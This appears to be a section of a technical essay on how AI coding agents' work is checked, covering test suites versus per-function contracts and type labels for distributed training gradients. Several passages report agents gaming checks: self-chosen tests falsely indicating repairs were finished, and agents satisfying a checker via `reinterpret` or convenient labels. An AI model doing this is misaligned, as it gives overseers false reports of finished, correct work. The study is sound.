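Someone has to write local goals, whereas an existing reference or test suite is ready to use. Willison (2025), in *I ported JustHTML from Python to JavaScript with Codex CLI and GPT-5.2*, needed two initial prompts and a few small additions. After four and a half hours he had a JavaScript library that passed 9,200 html5lib tests, without anyone having written a contract for each function. Bun's port to Rust relied on an existing suite with a million assertions and on reviews by other instances of Claude. Willison notes that the port had been running inside Claude Code for nearly a month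 and that hardly anyone had noticed.

Writing goals for 500 functions would be a large job for a person, and a model would get many of them wrong. The models that Richter and Wehrheim tested wrote a sound contract at the first attempt for 67% to 81% of short problems. At those rates, between 95 and 167 of 500 contracts would reject correct code, and the agent might then change that code to satisfy them. Tests have similar problems. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) found that in 56% of runs the agents never measured which code their tests covered, and that a finished suite could pass while preserving an error in the program.

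Local goals also commit a program to a division into parts before anyone knows whether that division is good. An agent that reorganises a parser's functions, as JustHTML's agent had to, can still use tests of the whole parser but not unit tests of the old functions.

These projects had an advantage that many global goals lack. Most html5lib tests give the parser a short piece of HTML, so a failure involves little code and is nearly as easy to trace as a local one. The projects also didn't have to write their tests, because other people already had. Even a good suite covers only what its writers thought to test. *Did AI Rewrite PostgreSQL in Rust?* discusses a version of the database PostgreSQL written by a model. Its speed led one programmer to ask whether `fsync`, the command that forces data onto the disk, was switched on. A database that skips this step gives the same answers and runs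 faster, but it can lose data in a power cut. The developer describes the program as not ready for production.

The other part of the case is that strong models can reason from a failure, or even from a bug report, to its cause. On Lin and colleagues' 200 bugs, Claude Code and Codex solved an average of only 1.25 percentage points fewer without running tests than with unlimited test runs, a difference that could be due to chance. Without running tests, Claude Code also used less than half as many tokens. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a survey, mentions an older system in which having the model predict the test results worked almost as well as running the tests.

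Those agents were using written descriptions of faults to repair programs that mostly worked. In *CheckerBench* (2026), agents instead write new programs that search other code for security faults. They succeeded on 39.7% of 300 tasks with full feedback, and withholding the output of the compiler and the analysis tool lowered the success rate by at least 26 percentage points.

Lin and colleagues also found that, with Claude Code and Codex, 81% to 100% of the failed repairs had passed the checks that the agent chose to run. The agents had usually found the right file, but their own tests wrongly indicated that the repair was finished. A stronger model may need less help finding an error, but it still needs an expected result that it didn't make up itself.

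## Distributed training code: type checking against comparing numbers

Programmers have tried both a global and a local goal for code that trains a neural network on many processors. The global goal is to match the numbers from a run on one processor. The local goal is to label every value with how it relates to its counterparts on the other processors and have a checker verify the labels.

### Why the backward pass needs communication

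Training repeats three steps. The forward pass computes the network's output and a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. The backward pass computes a gradient for each weight, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. An optimiser then adjusts each weight slightly to lower the loss. PyTorch, a widely used training library, derives the backward pass automatically from the forward pass.

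Large networks don't fit on one GPU, so developers split the work across several. Every GPU runs the same program on its own share of the data, and the GPUs exchange results through operations called collectives. An all-gather joins the pieces from all GPUs and gives each GPU the whole. An all-reduce adds up the numbers from all GPUs and gives each GPU the total. A reduce-scatter also adds them up, but gives each GPU only one piece of the total.

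In *Why Distributed Training Is Hard*, an article from the AI company Runway, Zhang (2026) splits a three-line module that multiplies tokens by a learned scale. Here is the same calculation with one number per token. The tokens are 3 and 5 and the scale is 2, so the outputs are 6 and 10. The loss is their sum, 16. Raising either token by 1 raises the loss by 2, so each token's gradient is 2. Raising the scale by 1 raises the loss by 3 + 5, so the scale's gradient is 8.

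Now suppose two GPUs each have one token and a copy of the scale. One GPU computes 6, the other computes 10, and an all-gather correctly gives both the list [6, 10]. But in the backward pass, each GPU computes the scale's gradient from its own token alone. One gets 3 and the other gets 5, so the program needs an all-reduce to give both the sum, 8.

This step is easy to forget because the forward pass has no corresponding step, as both GPUs already had the scale and didn't need to send it. Leaving it out raises no error, since 3 is as valid a number as 8. If the optimiser subtracts a tenth of the gradient, both copies of the scale should fall to 1.2. Without the step, they become 1.7 and 1.5, and training continues with two slightly different networks.

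### How a gradient comes out doubled

An unnecessary sum also gives wrong gradients. Both GPUs compute the loss from the full list of outputs, so both start the backward pass with the same list of output gradients, [1, 1]. PyTorch's backward step for an all-gather is a reduce-scatter, which adds the two lists to get [2, 2] and gives each GPU one entry. The tokens' gradients are then 4 instead of 2. On eight GPUs they would be eight times too large.

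Each GPU here holds a complete copy of the gradient, so it should just keep its own entry. The reduce-scatter would be correct if each GPU held a different contribution to the gradient. You can't tell from the numbers alone which case applies.

| Version | Tokens' gradients | Scale's gradient on each GPU |
|---|---|---|
| One GPU (correct) | 2 and 2 | 8 |
| Two GPUs, PyTorch's all-gather | 4 and 4 | 6 and 10 |
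| Each GPU keeps its own entry | 2 and 2 | 3 and 5 |
| The same, with an all-reduce for the scale | 2 and 2 | 8 and 8 |

Zhang needed three custom functions to get every gradient in the module right, and a harmless-looking rewrite can make the gradients wrong again. The module computes the scale by multiplying a weight by conditioning data, such as a label for the image. The rewrite copies the conditioning data out to the tokens before multiplying by the weight, which gives the same result. But Zhang says the programmer must now remove the all-reduce from the weight, or its gradient will silently double.

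That seems to be the wrong tensor (array of numbers). After the rewrite, the weight multiplies data that differ between the GPUs, so its gradient must still be summed across them. The conditioning data's gradient no longer needs summing, because the custom function that splits the data already collects the full gradient on both GPUs. Another sum would double it. If an article about these bugs can mix up the two tensors, a programmer or a model easily could too.

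### Comparing with a run on one GPU

Developers commonly look for such bugs by training a small model both ways and comparing the losses, which can be slow. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in one version of Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's training framework, that made the GPUs select the wrong word representations. The loss took 4,000 training steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to differ from the correct run's by 3%.

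As with GPU kernels, someone has to choose a tolerance for rounding, because splitting a sum among GPUs changes the order of the additions. Training often uses 16-bit numbers, which make the rounding errors larger. The comparison will miss bugs whose effects stay within the tolerance.

The largest models don't fit on one GPU, so there is no single-GPU run to compare with. The weights of Llama 3 405B alone take 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. Lu, Miao and colleagues (2025) point out in *TrainVerify* that a smaller test can miss bugs that appear only at full scale. A difference in the loss also doesn't show where the fault is. Developers and users of Megatron-LM discussed one incorrectly scaled loss for months before they found the cause. Lu and colleagues counted 79 bugs in how three training frameworks split up the work, 26 of which involved communication.

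TTrace compares the two versions module by module, checking the output and gradients of each. To locate a fault, it gives each module the same input in both versions, so an error in one module can't spread to the next. It sets the tolerance by running the single-GPU version twice, changing the input by about one rounding error the second time, and measuring how much the results differ. In the cases that Jiang and colleagues plotted, bugs caused errors roughly 100 times as large as rounding did. TTrace found the word-representation bug in 54 seconds, after one training step. It also detected ten other known bugs and three new ones.

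This makes errors much easier to locate, but TTrace still covers only the inputs and settings that somebody tries, and it needs a version of the model that fits on one GPU. TrainVerify turns the single-device program and the distributed plan into algebraic expressions, and a solver proves that they are equal for every input, without running the model. The proof for a plan that spreads Llama 3 405B over 8,192 GPUs took 47 hours, which is acceptable before a training run of several weeks. TrainVerify also detected all 14 real bugs that Lu and colleagues recreated.

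TrainVerify's proofs treat numbers as exact and assume that the communication libraries and GPU kernels work. The tool also needs a framework that records its plan as a graph, so it can't be applied directly to Megatron-LM. Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues (2025) verified the same Llama model in under three minutes by another method, described in *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks*. But they tested only inference, which has no backward pass, and used 32 processor cores, so the two times aren't comparable.

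### Four labels for values on many GPUs

In all these methods, the distributed program has to match a complete reference. The library spmd_types, which Pawakapan (2026), in *SPMD types in TorchTitan*, describes, checks each operation by itself. SPMD stands for "single program, multiple data", the arrangement in which every GPU runs the same code on different data. Each tensor gets one of four labels:

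| Label | Values on the GPUs | Label of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Replicate (R) | The same on every GPU | Partial |
| Invariant (I) | The same on every GPU, which all do the same computation with it | Invariant |
| Varying (V) | May differ | Varying |
| Partial (P) | Contributions that still have to be added up | Replicate |

Replicate and Invariant tensors look identical in the forward pass and differ only in their gradients. In the two-token example, the scale is Replicate because the GPUs apply it to different tokens, so its gradient arrives in two parts, 3 and 5. The gathered list of outputs is Invariant because both GPUs compute the same loss from it. A tensor has a separate label for each way of dividing the work, so it may be Varying across GPUs that process different examples and Invariant across GPUs that share one layer.

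The labels before and after a forward step determine the backward step:

| Forward step | Change of label | Backward step |
|---|---|---|
| All-gather | Varying to Replicate | Reduce-scatter |
| All-gather | Varying to Invariant | Each GPU keeps its own piece |
| All-reduce | Partial to Invariant | No communication |
| Change of label only | Invariant to Replicate | All-reduce |

The first two rows show the two meanings of all-gather that PyTorch's ordinary version doesn't distinguish. A programmer who gathers the outputs as Replicate will still get doubled gradients in the example, but if they also assert that the outputs are Invariant, the checker reports the conflict. The last row shows the step that programmers forget, because it does nothing in the forward pass.

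The checker also restricts what a program can do with a Partial value. Suppose two GPUs hold 3 and 5 as contributions to a sum of 8. Doubling each gives 6 and 10, which add up to 16, the correct answer. Squaring each gives 9 and 25, which add up to 34 instead of 64. So the checker allows only linear operations until the program has added the contributions.

Edward Yang, who wrote the first version of spmd_types, took the design from JAX, another machine-learning library. *The JAX sharding type system* (ezyang, 2026) explains JAX's version, in which Replicate and Partial are called "reduced" and "unreduced". In *Megatron via shard_map* (ezyang, 2026), Yang notes that JAX usually inserts a missing conversion automatically. spmd_types reports an error instead, and the programmer has to write the conversion, which takes more work but keeps every communication step visible in the code.

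### A normalisation layer with a missing step

In slides from its European conference, PyTorch (2026) applies the checker to RMSNorm, a common layer. RMSNorm divides each token's numbers by their root mean square, a measure of their typical size, and multiplies the result by a learned weight. At first, every GPU in a group does this for the whole text, so the input, the weight and the output are all Invariant.

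To save memory, the developer then gives each GPU a different part of the text. The input and output become Varying:

```python
def forward(self, input):
    spmd.assert_type(input,       {TP: spmd.V})  # entry
    spmd.assert_type(self.weight, {TP: spmd.I})  # entry
    out = rms_norm(input, self.weight)
    spmd.assert_type(out,         {TP: spmd.V})  # exit
    return out
```

`TP` (tensor parallelism) names the group of GPUs that share the layer. The entry and exit assertions work like those on an ordinary function, but they check labels instead of values. The formula hasn't changed and the output is still right, but each GPU now computes the weight's gradient from its own part of the text, so the copies of the weight will diverge.

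The checker stops at the call to `rms_norm` with the message "Invariant type on axis TP cannot mix with other types". It lists the label of each input and suggests the missing conversion, `invariant_to_replicate`. The developer can repair the layer by adding a line before the call and passing the converted weight to `rms_norm`:

```python
weight = spmd.invariant_to_replicate(self.weight, TP)
```

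This line does nothing in the forward pass and adds up the gradients in the backward pass. Alternatively, the developer can change the weight's entry assertion to Replicate. The gradient then leaves the layer as Partial, and other code has to add it up.

One of the three new bugs that TTrace found in Megatron-LM was of this kind. The framework didn't synchronise the weights of a similar normalisation layer when each GPU had a different part of the text. TTrace needed a reference run to find the bug, but type checking can find such an error from the labels on this one layer, and the error message includes a fix.

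### What the labels guarantee

The slides include the claim that "well-typed programs always have correct derivatives", but no proof of it. The claim means that the backward pass computes the true gradient of whatever the forward pass computes. If someone leaves out the square root in RMSNorm, the program is still well-typed and has correct gradients for the wrong formula. The wrong loss scaling in Megatron-LM would probably have passed type checking too, because the labels don't record what number the program divides by.

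The checker can also miss an error if a label is wrong. For example, it reports no error if the GPUs start with different random weights and the programmer labels those weights Invariant. The library also lets programmers bypass the check with `reinterpret`, which changes a label without changing the numbers. If one GPU holds the piece [1, 2] and the other holds [3, 4], a programmer who relabels them from Varying to Partial and then sums them gets [4, 6] instead of [1, 2, 3, 4].

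The Varying label doesn't record how the pieces fit together, so the type checker would accept code that joins them in the wrong order. A fifth label, Shard, records the dimension along which the program has cut a tensor, which lets the checker catch some of these errors. When the pieces don't fit a regular pattern, spmd_types falls back to Varying.

These labels also differ from Java's types in that they are checked while the program runs. The developer switches checking on, and the library examines each operation as it occurs. One machine can simulate many GPUs, so an agent can run the check without a cluster. Like an assertion, the check covers only code that the run reaches. But the labels don't depend on the numbers in the tensors, so one run covers all the numbers that would lead the program through the same steps.

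### Using both checks in TorchTitan

TorchTitan is a framework for training large models with PyTorch. In August 2026 its developers made spmd_types the default for most kinds of training. They checked the change with a numerical comparison as well as the type checker. Pawakapan reports that the old and new versions use the same communication patterns and produce "bitwise-identical numerics", meaning that the results match bit for bit.

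Such an exact match is possible because the reference was the old distributed code rather than a run on one GPU. Both versions do the same operations in the same order, so they round the same way and no tolerance is needed. *Config-Based Sharding and Full DTensor Adoption in TorchTitan* (Huang, 2026) describes how the team tested an earlier stage of the work. They started both versions from the same random seed, made the GPUs run deterministically, and compared the loss and the overall size of the gradients. The two versions matched exactly on both measures, for two models and every combination of splitting methods the team tested.

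Checking the gradients as well as the loss matters because Adam, a common optimiser, divides each gradient by its recent typical size. Doubling every gradient therefore hardly changes the loss curve, but it doubles the measured gradient size.

That earlier stage used DTensor, PyTorch's older labeling system, which has one label for values that are the same on every GPU. DTensor chooses the forward and backward communication separately, so its labels don't determine where the program should add up gradients. Huang lists wrong gradient sums among the bugs the team had to fix. This supports separating Replicate from Invariant, although Huang doesn't say which of the bugs the new labels would have caught.

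Comparing numbers and checking labels can each catch mistakes that the other misses. A wrong formula or label in the new code would usually change the numbers, so the comparison would detect it. If the new code exactly reproduced a mistake in the old code, the numbers would match, but the type checker could expose the mistake if it involved a missing sum. The checker can also examine combinations of settings for which nobody has compared numbers. Neither check would find a wrong formula that both versions share.

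### A checker written with AI

A wrong typing rule in spmd_types could let a faulty program through, so the library is part of the trusted base. *AI-assisted programming for spmd_types* (ezyang, 2026) says that Yang wrote the library "entirely with AI" and was as comfortable being accountable for it as for handwritten code.

Yang wrote the first draft of the design document by hand and used it as the initial prompt. For each change, Claude wrote the code and Yang read every line, sending anything surprising back to Claude as a question or a correction until the code made sense. Reading was the slowest part. The method also depends on the reviewer's expertise, since Yang knew the whole design and could have written the library without help.

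This is much closer supervision than most model-written code gets, but it still relies on a person reading the code, not on a proof. Yang accepts that some of the code will not be fully understood, and argues that this is often true of handwritten code too. He worries more about the overall design and the public interface, which are harder to change later than a faulty function.

Developers switch off the checking code for training runs, so a bug in it can't change the results. But the library's communication functions do run during training, and a bug in one of them could produce wrong gradients in a well-typed program. The bitwise comparison tests these functions, because the old version used different code for the same steps.

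### Whether the labels help agents

Nobody has yet reported how often agents write correct distributed code with and without these labels. In *Parallel Agents ❤️ Sapling* (ezyang), Yang describes using several agents at once while introducing strict checking to a realistic codebase, but gives no success rates. Yang also noticed that colleagues who used AI on the library needed different numbers of review rounds, so an informal comparison could be misleading.

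The closest experiments didn't test whether spmd_types labels help models write distributed code. Pyrefly's comparison of agents with and without a type checker covered ordinary Python types. *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026) had agents write distributed machine-learning code and graded it against PyTorch on one GPU, which is the global goal. When the open model Qwen3.8-27B was given hints about the communication library, 8 of its 11 answers ran faster on 16 GPUs than PyTorch's own distributed version. This shows that models can write such code against a reference, but the agents didn't use spmd_types.

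The case for giving agents these labels therefore rests on the general argument for local goals. The RMSNorm error fits that argument, because the checker finds it quickly, points to the line and suggests a repair. But an agent could also satisfy the checker by calling `reinterpret` or choosing a convenient label, much as agents use `any` in TypeScript. An experiment would have to give the same agents the same tasks with and without the checker, and compare the gradients with a reference the agents couldn't see. The result would matter to TorchTitan's developers, who, according to PyTorch's *Distributed* page, want agents to use the framework to explore research ideas.
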